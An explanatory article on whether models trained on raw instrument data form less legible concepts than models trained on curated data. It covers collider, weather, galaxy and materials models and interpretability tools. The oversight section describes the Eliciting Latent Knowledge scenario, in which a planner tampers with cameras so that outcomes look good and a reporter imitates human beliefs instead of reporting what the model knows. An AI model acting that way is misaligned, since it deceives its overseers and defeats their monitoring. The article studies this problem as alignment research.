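# Training AI models on raw instrument data or on human-curated representations, and what it does to interpretability

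## What is raw data, what is a curated representation, and when is a concept legible?

Scientists train machine-learning models on particle collisions, galaxy images, microscope slides and satellite measurements of the atmosphere. Some models learn from raw instrument data, which are measurements with little human processing, such as detector readings or satellite radiances (the strength of the radiation arriving at the satellite). Others learn from a curated representation, which is data that people have converted into chosen quantities, labels, catalogues or reconstructions. The smallest unit of curation is the hand-made feature, a quantity that an expert designed and a program computes, such as the mass of a spray of particles.

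Curation puts human concepts into the data before training begins. A model trained on data closer to the sensor's output has more room to form its own concepts, which people might find harder to understand. Whether they do is an open question that matters to anyone who wants to learn science from such a model or check it. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines "raw" and "understand", since both words are ambiguous.

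### How a network learns

A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. The first layer takes in numbers that describe one case, such as the energies and directions of the particles in a collision. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the answer to the next layer. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, but nobody specifies what the middle layers should compute.

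A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input; many physicists call them the latent representation. If a layer has 64 units, its activations are a point in a 64-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mix of the 64 numbers. Researchers can look in this space for any concepts the network has formed.

The target can be a label supplied by a person or a simulator. In self-supervised training, it comes from the data itself. The program hides part of each example, and the network has to predict that part from the rest. *FM4NPP* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to sPHENIX, a detector at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. A collision there leaves hundreds to thousands of "spacepoints", each a position with a deposit of energy. For every point, the network must predict the coordinates of its nearest neighbours among the points farther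 out from the beam. It would be hard to do this well without learning something about the paths of particle tracks, although this stage of training uses no track labels.

Their model is a foundation model, meaning a large model that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, Hallin (2025) adds the practical condition that the adapted model must outperform the same network without the earlier training. She does not require self-supervision, because particle physicists have good simulators and can get labels in bulk.

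### From detector signals to jets

CMS is one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. When a particle crosses one of its sensors, the sensor produces an electrical signal called a hit. *Portable acceleration of CMS computing workflows with coprocessors as a service* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes how fast selection algorithms, called the trigger, cut the data rate from 40 terabytes a second to about 10 gigabytes a second by keeping only the collisions that look interesting. So even the rawest data on file have already been selected using criteria that people wrote.

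Software then converts the stored hits into positions and energies, and combines these into tracks (the paths of charged particles) and clusters (patches of deposited energy). *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes the steps. Track-finding typically starts from three hits, collects further hits that fit, computes a trajectory and drops poor candidates. An algorithm called particle flow then combines tracks and clusters into a list of particles of five kinds. Its rules encode a lot of physics. For instance, a cluster in the electromagnetic calorimeter counts as a photon if no track points to it.

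Another algorithm groups nearby particles into jets, the sprays that quarks and gluons leave behind. From a jet, physicists compute observables. The simplest is the number of particles. Another is the girth,

w = Σ pᵢ ΔRᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the momentum of particle i across the beam and ΔRᵢ its angular distance from the jet's axis. Broad jets have a large girth.

According to the Collaboration's 2024 figures, one collision takes up about 1,000 kilobytes as raw data, 480 in the first reconstructed format, 35–60 in the next and 1–2 in the smallest. These sizes partly explain why so few studies start with raw data. *A Ceph S3 Object Data Store for HEP* (2023) reports that CMS usually keeps the raw tier on tape, and that even the 480-kilobyte tier is too big to keep on disk for the whole experiment.

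Papers that call their inputs raw or low-level usually use data that software has already processed. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies a network that works on "raw information about jet constituents". That information consists of each particle's momentum, energy, angles, charge and type, which is the kind of list that particle flow produces. Park and colleagues use less processed data, but their network still receives spacepoints rather than sensor readings. The sPHENIX tracking chamber has about 160,000 channels with 260 time samples each, or 41.6 million readings, which conventional software reduces to the spacepoints.

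### From satellite radiances to reanalysis

NASA's *Data Processing Levels* sorts Earth science data into five levels by how much they have been processed. Level 0 is instrument data at full resolution, with transmission artefacts removed. Level 1 adds time stamps and calibration, and converts the readings to instrument units. Level 2 contains geophysical variables derived from the readings, at the locations where they were taken. Level 3 puts these variables on a regular grid, and Level 4 is the output of models or analyses that combine several measurements.

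Reanalyses are among the most heavily curated data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) defines a reanalysis as a gridded reconstruction of the atmosphere produced by data assimilation, which merges scattered observations with a background forecast from a physical model. Where instruments are sparse, the reanalysis relies on the model's equations, so a network trained on it learns partly from those equations. The best-known AI weather models were trained on a reanalysis called ERA5.

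Even projects that avoid reanalysis altogether clean their data first. OCELOT, a prototype at the US weather service, learns only from observations, but its data checks include rejecting surface reports in which the dew point exceeds the air temperature (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026, *OCELOT*). This check is sensible, but it builds some meteorological knowledge into the data before training. "Raw" is a matter of degree in both fields, so comparing two models means little without knowing how processed each one's training data was.

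### Three places where people shape what a model learns

Human concepts can enter a model through its training targets and architecture as well as its inputs. Training a network to output temperature on a grid strongly favours an internal representation of temperature on a grid, whatever the inputs were. Designers can also build a symmetry, a coordinate system or separate parts for separate tasks into the architecture, which is the way the network is connected.

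Aardvark Weather shows why a model's inputs should be distinguished from its training targets. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) built it to forecast from observations alone, with no conventional forecast as input, so it is easy to classify as a raw-data model. But they put the satellite data on a grid beforehand and trained the first module to turn observations into ERA5 fields. They trained the second to predict later ERA5 fields from earlier ones, then fine-tuned it on the first module's estimates. The three modules follow the stages of a conventional forecasting centre: estimate the state of the atmosphere, step it forward, and produce local forecasts. If researchers found textbook meteorology inside Aardvark, the targets could explain it, so the finding would be little evidence about the effect of raw inputs.

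| Model | Described by | Inputs | Training targets | Built-in structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM4NPP | Park and colleagues | Spacepoints from simulated collisions | Neighbouring spacepoints | Points ordered from the beam outwards |
| Learned particle flow at CMS | The CMS Collaboration | Tracks and clusters from existing software | Simulated particles | General-purpose transformer network |
| L-GATr | Hallin | Momenta of the particles in a jet | Labels for the type of jet | Symmetry of special relativity |
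| Aardvark | Vaughan and colleagues | Observations, with satellite data on a grid | ERA5, then station readings | Modules that mirror the forecasting pipeline |
| OCELOT | Gholoubi and colleagues | Quality-controlled observations | Later observations | One encoder per instrument, shared mesh on a sphere |

OCELOT and its European predecessor, GraphDOP, go further than Aardvark by removing reanalysis from the targets as well as the inputs. Each of the five involves human choices in at least one column.

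Much of the "detector data" in particle physics comes from simulation programs that encode existing theory, so a network can learn from very low-level inputs and still learn only physics that people wrote down. Of the ten collider models that Hallin compares, four need neither labels nor simulation for their initial training. The model in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026) combines self-supervised learning with physics-informed supervision, on 500 million simulated collisions.

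### What scientists mean by "interpretable"

Researchers do not agree on what makes a concept legible. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed sixteen papers on methods that find equations in data. By their count, all sixteen treat a short equation as interpretable. Eight also call for its behaviour to be easy to predict across a wide range of inputs, and only two call for the physical mechanism behind the terms.

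Rowan and Doostan disagree with the majority, and their best example is Kepler. His laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but he did not know why they held. Newton derived them some seventy years later from his mechanics and the law of gravity. Rowan and Doostan instead call a learned model interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model that does. The length of the model doesn't matter. A formula for the energy stored in a stretched material counts as interpretable even if it is a large neural network, because engineers know what role it plays. They accept the awkward consequence that a truly new basic principle cannot be interpretable.

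Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, use a more permissive definition, in which interpreting a model means translating the concepts it has learned into language that people understand. They also observe that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept one already suspects, but usually very difficult to find one that nobody had in mind, which bears directly on raw data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) calls a universal definition "elusive" and suggests that each field set its own criteria.

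A concept represented inside a model is legible if an expert can name it, pick it out in new cases and show that the model uses it. This standard is more workable than derivation from first principles, which is too much to ask of a single concept. For example, an astronomer can recognise a direction that tracks the roundness of galaxies without deriving anything. Legibility breaks down into four tests, roughly from weak to strong.

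1. Decoding: a researcher can read the quantity off the activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple linear model fitted for the purpose.
2. Single direction: one direction carries the quantity, and a method that had no labels can find it. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate concepts, is one such method.
3. Naming: an expert who studies what drives the direction can say what it stands for, and the name holds up on new data.
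4. Use: when a researcher alters the direction, the model's output changes as the name predicts.

The second test needs its clause about labels. A linear probe always yields some direction, because the fitting procedure builds one to order.

### Decodable, but without a name

Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics*, took a network that reconstructs particles in simulated collisions and froze its weights. They then asked whether its activations reveal a jet's flavour, the kind of quark it came from. No flavour labels had entered the network's training. A linear probe with 387 adjustable numbers nevertheless separated bottom-quark jets from light ones with an AUC of about 0.977, and from charm-quark jets with about 0.922. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one;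 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Flavour easily passes the decoding test but none beyond it. The network produces 2,048 activations per particle, and Mokhtar and colleagues write that these dimensions have "no fixed physical meaning". The 128 directions along which the activations vary most hold only 55% of the variation, so the information is spread thinly. The probe combines all 128. Nobody has identified a single direction that represents "bottom quark", though nobody in this study was looking for one.

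The decoding result may also just reflect information already in the inputs. Particles that contain a bottom quark travel a measurable distance before they decay, and the network's inputs include two numbers for how far each track is displaced. If this information isn't lost as it passes through the network, it will still be present in the final layers, whether or not the network has formed a concept of it.

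One of their checks shows that a separate flavour classifier relies on the original network's activations, but not whether the network itself relies on anything like flavour when it reconstructs particles. They fed the activations to the classifier, then set those of electrically neutral particles to zero, and the classifier's AUC for bottom against charm fell from 0.970 to 0.961.

Vent and colleagues found that five directions in their quark–gluon network are enough to recover its full performance. They tried to name the leading directions by comparing them with standard jet observables, but found no single observable that matched the fourth strongly or uniquely. The model may well use such a direction, in which case it would pass the test of use but fail the test of naming. Wetzel and colleagues similarly warn that people can learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each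 unit contributes, and still find the features inscrutable.

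## Why might raw data lead to less legible concepts, and why might it not?

A simple probe can recover a jet's flavour from a particle-flow network, but nobody has found a direction in the network that represents it. Some general arguments suggest that this pattern should be common in models trained on raw data, while others suggest that such models should learn much the same concepts that people use. All the arguments have gaps, but they are useful because they predict different results on the tests of legibility.

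### Prediction does not fix the coordinates

Self-supervised training rewards a network only for good predictions. If two internal descriptions of a galaxy allow equally good predictions, the training objective does not favor the one astronomers use.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that when two or more independent factors generate the data, a method that sees only the data can't recover the factors one by one without further assumptions about the method and the data. Infinitely many other sets of factors would generate exactly the same data, and in these sets every factor depends on all the original ones.

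A small example shows why. Suppose that a galaxy's size z₁ and colour z₂ are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Because u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they are again independent standard normal variables. The joint density of the original pair, (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), depends only on the distance from the origin, so no rotation changes it.

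If an image is a function of size and colour, it is also a function of u₁ and u₂, and every image has the same probability either way. A network with one unit for u₁ and another for u₂ can therefore predict the images as well as a network with units for size and colour. But when the galaxy's size increases by one, both the u₁ and u₂ units shift by 0.71, and astronomers have no word for "size plus colour".

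Rotating independent variables usually makes them dependent, which a method could detect, but normal variables are an exception. The general proof therefore transforms each factor into a normal variable, rotates the factors, and then reverses the transformation.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe a similar freedom in the linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one linear map and reconstructs it with another. The second map can undo any invertible mixing of the compressed numbers, so every such mixing gives the same reconstruction error. The training procedure determines which mixing the network learns.

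After a plain rotation, size is still a direction, (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so a linear probe fitted to known sizes would find it. But the rotation makes single units hard to read and gives a label-free method no basis for selecting the size direction. Nonlinear mixing can make the linear probe fail too. If this argument is right, self-supervised models will often pass the decoding test and fail the single-direction test.

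*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem covers only independent factors, but says a similar result is likely for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same authors, adds that real data may have structure that favours one solution over the others. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that data has one such structure, in which only a few concepts apply to any given case.

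The theorem also doesn't depend on how processed the data are. A network trained without labels on a catalogue of sizes and colours can mix the columns just as easily. Using human labels as training targets can favour one representation over others that fit the data equally well, so this argument concerns targets more than inputs.

### Hand-made features set a ceiling

The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be the raw data, Y the thing to predict and g(X) a set of hand-made features. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

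I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

The proof takes one line. The information that X and g(X) jointly carry about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; g(X) | X) = I(Y; g(X)) + I(Y; X | g(X)).

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who has X can compute g(X). The last term on the right cannot be negative, and it is the information about Y that is in X but not in the features.

The girth of a jet, for example, is the momentum-weighted average distance of its particles from the axis. Two equally common kinds of jet might each have four particles of equal momentum. In one kind, all four are at a distance of 0.2. In the other, two are on the axis and two are at 0.4, on opposite sides. Both kinds have a girth of 0.2, so the girth carries no information about which kind a jet is, while the list of particles carries one bit.

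Unlike a model given only the girth, a model given the particles can use the difference, perhaps through a concept that physicists have no name for. Something similar has happened in chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts how learned encoders outperformed hand-crafted descriptors at predicting molecular properties.

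But the information that the features discard may be easy to name. In the jet example, that information is the spread of the distances, which a physicist would probably think of within minutes. The inequality also ignores computation and assumes unlimited data, so with few examples a network may do better when given the girth than when given the full list. And it doesn't limit how a model uses its inputs, so a network can combine fifty named features into something unreadable.

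The inequality is most useful for deciding where to look for unnamed concepts. If a model restricted to named quantities is as accurate as one trained on raw data, the task doesn't require unnamed concepts, although the raw-data model may have formed some anyway. If the raw-data model is more accurate, it uses information that the named quantities leave out or that the other model failed to extract from them.

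### The instrument leaves its mark

A galaxy's light crosses space and often the Earth's atmosphere before a telescope's optics and detectors record a distorted part of it. Software then calibrates the result, and a catalogue may add another layer of inference. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, call these steps "lossy and survey dependent". A network that has to predict hidden pixels will do better if it models the blur and noise, so some of its directions should track properties of the telescope instead of the galaxy.

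Directions that represent instrument artefacts need not be illegible, since a detector engineer may recognise the artefact at once. Curated data also have artefacts, such as the quirks of a catalogue's software or the errors of a reanalysis's physical model. A direction that mixes an artefact with a physical quantity is a bigger problem. It might track a galaxy's distance in one telescope's images and something else in another's, in which case its label would be unreliable on new data.

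### The world may supply the concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is a reason to expect the opposite. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away from it. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. He claims that human concepts are mostly low-dimensional summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. In a set of slides, he adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

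If he is right, a network trained on raw data should rediscover textbook quantities without labels. Nuclear physics is one field where we can check this, by comparing what a network learns with the textbook variables.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish this claim from Wentworth's mathematical account of it, which defines natural abstractions as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. They formalise proofs of several of his theorems but criticise the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. The theorems alone do not show that trained networks learn these abstractions.

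A reader who commented on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that the success of science shows that useful abstractions exist, but not that there is only one useful set. The existence of rival scientific schools suggests that there can be several. A model could then have good concepts that differ from the ones people chose.

The prediction task also matters. Wentworth's argument concerns information that survives at a distance, while self-supervised training often involves predicting nearby detail, such as the next point on a particle track or the missing patch of an image. Scientific instruments exist largely to record detail that would otherwise be lost, so the hypothesis may apply less well to their data than to everyday objects.

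### Do capable models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: a model that handles more tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. On this view, models trained on raw and on curated data should grow more alike as they improve.

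Their main measure was neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an object's k nearest neighbours in one model's activations that are also among its k nearest in the other's. For unrelated models and a test set of n objects, this fraction would average k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 objects. The overlap between vision models given images and language models given the captions grew with capability.

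In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which similarity scores can rise without any real similarity. Scores that compare the whole layout of the activations are higher by chance in wider networks. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the objects in one model and measuring how similar the models looked with no true correspondence left. After the correction, the growth in global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which objects are neighbours remained.

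Shi and colleagues think global convergence is still an open question. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the best-layer score changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared language models at a fixed layer, the trend kept its original sign.

#### Galaxies

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of networks on galaxies that several telescopes had observed and whose physical properties astronomers had estimated separately. Only two of the families had learned mainly from astronomical data. Between adjacent sizes of the same architecture, activations overlapped more when the larger network gave better linear estimates of stellar mass, star formation and redshift (the stretching of light that increases with distance), with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.72. The overlap between one network's activations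 for images and another's for spectra also rose with the quality of these estimates. Global similarity showed no clear trend in most tests.

The effect of size was weaker. Neighbour overlap rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, against 48 expected by chance. In the DINOv3 family, it rose in only 9 of 27.

Duraphe and colleagues ran a harder test, using 45,000 galaxies seen by both the Subaru telescope in Hawaii and the James Webb Space Telescope. For each network, they fitted a linear formula to predict redshift from its activations for one telescope's images, then applied the formula unchanged to its activations for the other's. Within one telescope's images, the formulas had a mean R² of 0.503, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Across telescopes, they failed for all 31 networks, with a median R² of −1.43, even though neighbour overlap between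 the two sets of activations was well above chance in every case.

The instrument argument predicts this sort of failure, but the test doesn't isolate the instrument's effect. Webb records infrared light and Subaru mostly visible light, so the images also differ for physical reasons. A constant offset between the two sets of activations could also ruin the score even if the redshift direction were intact.

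In the two galaxy studies, known physics seems to account for part of what the networks have in common. When Borrell and colleagues removed the directions for mass, star formation and redshift from 21 pairs of networks, the overlap fell every time, whereas removing random directions did not lower it. Duraphe and colleagues statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, and most of the overlap remained. The remaining overlap could come from unfamiliar concepts, or from something as simple as a galaxy's orientation in the picture.

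#### Atoms and molecules

Results from tests on models of matter are more mixed. Many of these models are interatomic potentials, which use the types and positions of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the forces on them. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The more accurately a potential predicted energies, the more its activations resembled those of the best-performing model.

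Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured how well a linear map can rebuild one potential's activations from another's. The average error among four potentials was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is roughly useless, and it fell to 0.37 when they fitted a separate map for each neighbourhood. These errors did not surprise them, because a potential could store the energy in one feature and fill the others with unrelated information.

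Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven potentials after describing each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms. Global similarity was above 0.86 among three versions of the MACE architecture, yet neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair. This is the reverse of the galaxy result, where neighbourhoods gave the clearer signal. Overlap was near zero between the Orb-v3 potentials and those with built-in rotational symmetry, such as MACE, although Edamadaka and colleagues had found some Orb-v3 models strongly aligned with MACE. Shi and colleagues point out that Edamadaka's team averaged over all atoms in a structure while Li and Walsh compared single atoms, so the results may not conflict. They also note that Edamadaka's scores are not corrected for chance.

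Researchers also disagree about how much the training data matter. Edamadaka and colleagues found that potentials trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than potentials that shared only an architecture. But Chorna and colleagues found an average error of 0.31 among four MACE models trained on different datasets, less than half the error they found between models with different architectures, though those models also differed in their training data.

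Li and Walsh found that all seven potentials arranged the elements much as humans do in the periodic table, with the halogens together and a smooth path from fluorine to iodine. An untrained network showed no such order. But the potentials receive element types as inputs and learn from energies that physicists computed with quantum mechanics. Because these data are curated, the potentials' convergence is little evidence about models trained on raw data.

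#### Convergence with whom?

Even perfect convergence between models would not make their concepts legible. Rotating a model's activations by 45 degrees leaves every distance unchanged, so neighbour overlap and the usual global similarity scores cannot distinguish a model with separate units for size and colour from one whose units mix the two. Two models can also share a concept that no person has. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. If a direction responds to both dusty galaxies and old ones, the scores don't show whether it represents dust, age or either.

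Models can also have similar activations because they fail in the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues tested potentials on large molecules unlike those in most of their training data. Nearly all performed poorly, and their activations held almost the same incomplete information.

Whether models converge with people has to be tested separately. One option is to compare models with brain recordings, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) does for language models. For scientific models, the more direct test is whether experts can name what the models have learned.

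### Clearer at first, then alien

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had a conjecture that combines both sides. Evan Hubinger (2019) reported it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, until around human-level performance they begin to move towards "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

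Tests should be able to distinguish the confused stage from the alien stage, because a confused concept has no clean direction, while an alien concept should have one that affects the output but that experts can't name.

Olah's conjecture also complicates any comparison of raw with curated data. If the model trained on raw data is more accurate, a difference in legibility may be due to its capability rather than its data. A scientific model can also be far better than people at one narrow task and unable to do anything else, so any shift towards alien concepts might happen early in scientific models.

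There is little evidence for the conjecture. Hubinger's post gives a sketched curve and one comparison, in which the image classifier InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. Borrell and colleagues found that larger networks gave better linear estimates of galaxy properties, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.59 for the two telescopes. That fits the rising part of the curve, but they tested only whether quantities astronomers already know could be decoded from the networks.

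### Why a mismatch matters for oversight

People can be unable to find out what a model has learned even when it predicts its data perfectly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planner chooses actions whose predicted recordings look good to people, and some of these actions tamper with the camera. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the recording, but the recording looks fine.

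One possible remedy is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions about the world from the predictor's activations. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. On those cases, a reporter that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones would do as well as one that works out what a person watching the screen would believe. The two would give different answers only when the screen is misleading, which is when people have no reliable answers to train on.

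The further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, the harder they are to translate, while imitating a person's beliefs gets no harder. Training may then find a reporter that imitates before it finds one that translates. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one simple fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But an imitator can pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

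If a model had a legible concept of tampering, people could find the direction that represents it and monitor it. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. But the Center plans for the worst case, so its argument does not show that real models trained on sensor data have such a mismatch.

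The same problem can arise on a small scale in weather forecasting. A drifting satellite sensor and a warming atmosphere can produce similar readings. A network trained to predict those readings might represent the two causes separately, but a forecaster who can't identify the corresponding directions in its activations would see only the next predicted reading.

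## How can one tell whether a concept inside a model is legible?

A forecaster who wants to know whether a weather model separates sensor drift from real warming has to search the model's activations. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders help with the first two tests of legibility, which are whether a concept can be decoded from the activations and whether a single direction represents it. Comparing an autoencoder's directions with human labels suggests names for them, and researchers use steering and patching to test whether the model uses those directions. Researchers developed most of these tools on language models, so most of the evidence about how the tools fail comes from text.

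### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a known quantity y, such as a galaxy's redshift, from a model's activations h:

ŷ = w·h + b.

The researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled galaxies, and picks the weights w and constant b that make the squared errors as small as possible. She then scores the probe on galaxies that played no part in the fit, usually with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

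where ȳ is the average of y. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the probe predicts 0.12, 0.20 and 0.26. Its squared errors add up to 0.002. Guessing the average every time would give 0.02, so R² is 0.9.

A probe's score depends on the sample as well as the model. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) audited AION-1, a foundation model trained on images, spectra and catalogue entries from five sky surveys. A redshift probe scored 0.48 on the first rows of the data file, which all came from one small patch of sky, and 0.91 on a random sample.

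A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends fitting the same kind of probe to random labels as a control, then checking how much better it does on the real ones. The survey also recommends simple probes, because a complex one may itself compute the quantity. Even a sound result doesn't show that the model uses the quantity, as with jet flavour in the particle-flow network.

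Probes need labels, which is the biggest problem with using them to compare raw with curated training. An astronomer with a hundred catalogue columns can fit a hundred probes and list the textbook quantities that the model encodes, but the list would be the same if the model also had fifty concepts that nobody has named. Studies that rely on probes are therefore biased towards finding models legible, and the bias is probably stronger for models trained on raw data, which have more room for unnamed concepts.

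### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the equations for a common version, the TopK SAE:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

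Here x is the vector of activations. The encoder (the first line) subtracts a constant and computes one score for each entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to bring x̂ close to x, without using labels.

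In a small example, activations have only two numbers, K = 1, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For x = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps the 5 and reconstructs x exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For x = (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the SAE keeps the 3 and reconstructs (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. Real dictionaries are much bigger, for example 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time.

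Sparsity makes the SAE favour one set of axes, which prediction alone often does not do. Suppose every activation vector lies on one of two axes, like (2, 0) or (0, 2). With K = 1, a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs them all exactly. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, the best reconstruction of (2, 0) from a single entry is (1, 1), with a squared error of 2, so the SAE will favour the original axes.

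Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only work if the concepts are sparse. "Contains a supernova" is a sparse concept, since it applies to few images. But every galaxy has a size and every parcel of air has a temperature, so it's less clear that SAEs suit the continuous quantities common in physics. Researchers still use them on scientific models. For instance, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies a TopK SAE to a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity.

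### Naming a feature and testing its use

To name a feature, an expert usually looks at the cases where its value is highest. If a catalogue is available, she can also compare the feature with known quantities by rank correlation. She ranks the objects by the feature's value, ranks them again by, say, size, and takes the difference d between each object's two ranks. When there are no ties among n objects, the correlation is

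ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five galaxies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the feature and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on size, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only the order matters, so a feature that grows with the square of size gets the same ρ as one that grows in proportion to size. SAE features are zero for most objects, so many objects tie and share an average rank.

With thousands of features, some will match any label by luck. For 16,384 unrelated features and a sample of 100 galaxies, the best match to a given label would typically have a correlation of about 0.4. A second sample would expose most lucky matches, but it wouldn't separate quantities that are correlated in nature, such as a galaxy's mass and brightness, because a feature that tracks one will also correlate with the other.

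Steering tests whether the model uses a direction v. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations at one layer,

h̃ = h + αv,

and lets the later layers run as usual. If the name is right, the output should change accordingly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount an example from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in a language model to five times its normal maximum, and the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

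One can also test whether the model uses a direction by removing it. If the activation vector is h = (3, 4), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the output then gets worse, the model was probably using the direction. But if nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one case, stores the activations' component along the direction, and swaps it into a run on another case. If the second output moves towards the first, the direction carries information that the model uses.

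These causal tests provide stronger evidence than correlations, but they can be fragile. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on the open model Llama 3.1, they were able to steer the model, but the effects depended on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. A large enough push in any direction will change the output, so steering experiments need a control that applies a push of the same size in a random direction. Barez and colleagues add that steering can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, so it can show influence without explaining the mechanism.

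### Plausible features from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. To score each feature automatically, they had a language model write a description based on passages in which the feature fired (had a value above zero), then use the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages made it fire. For the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

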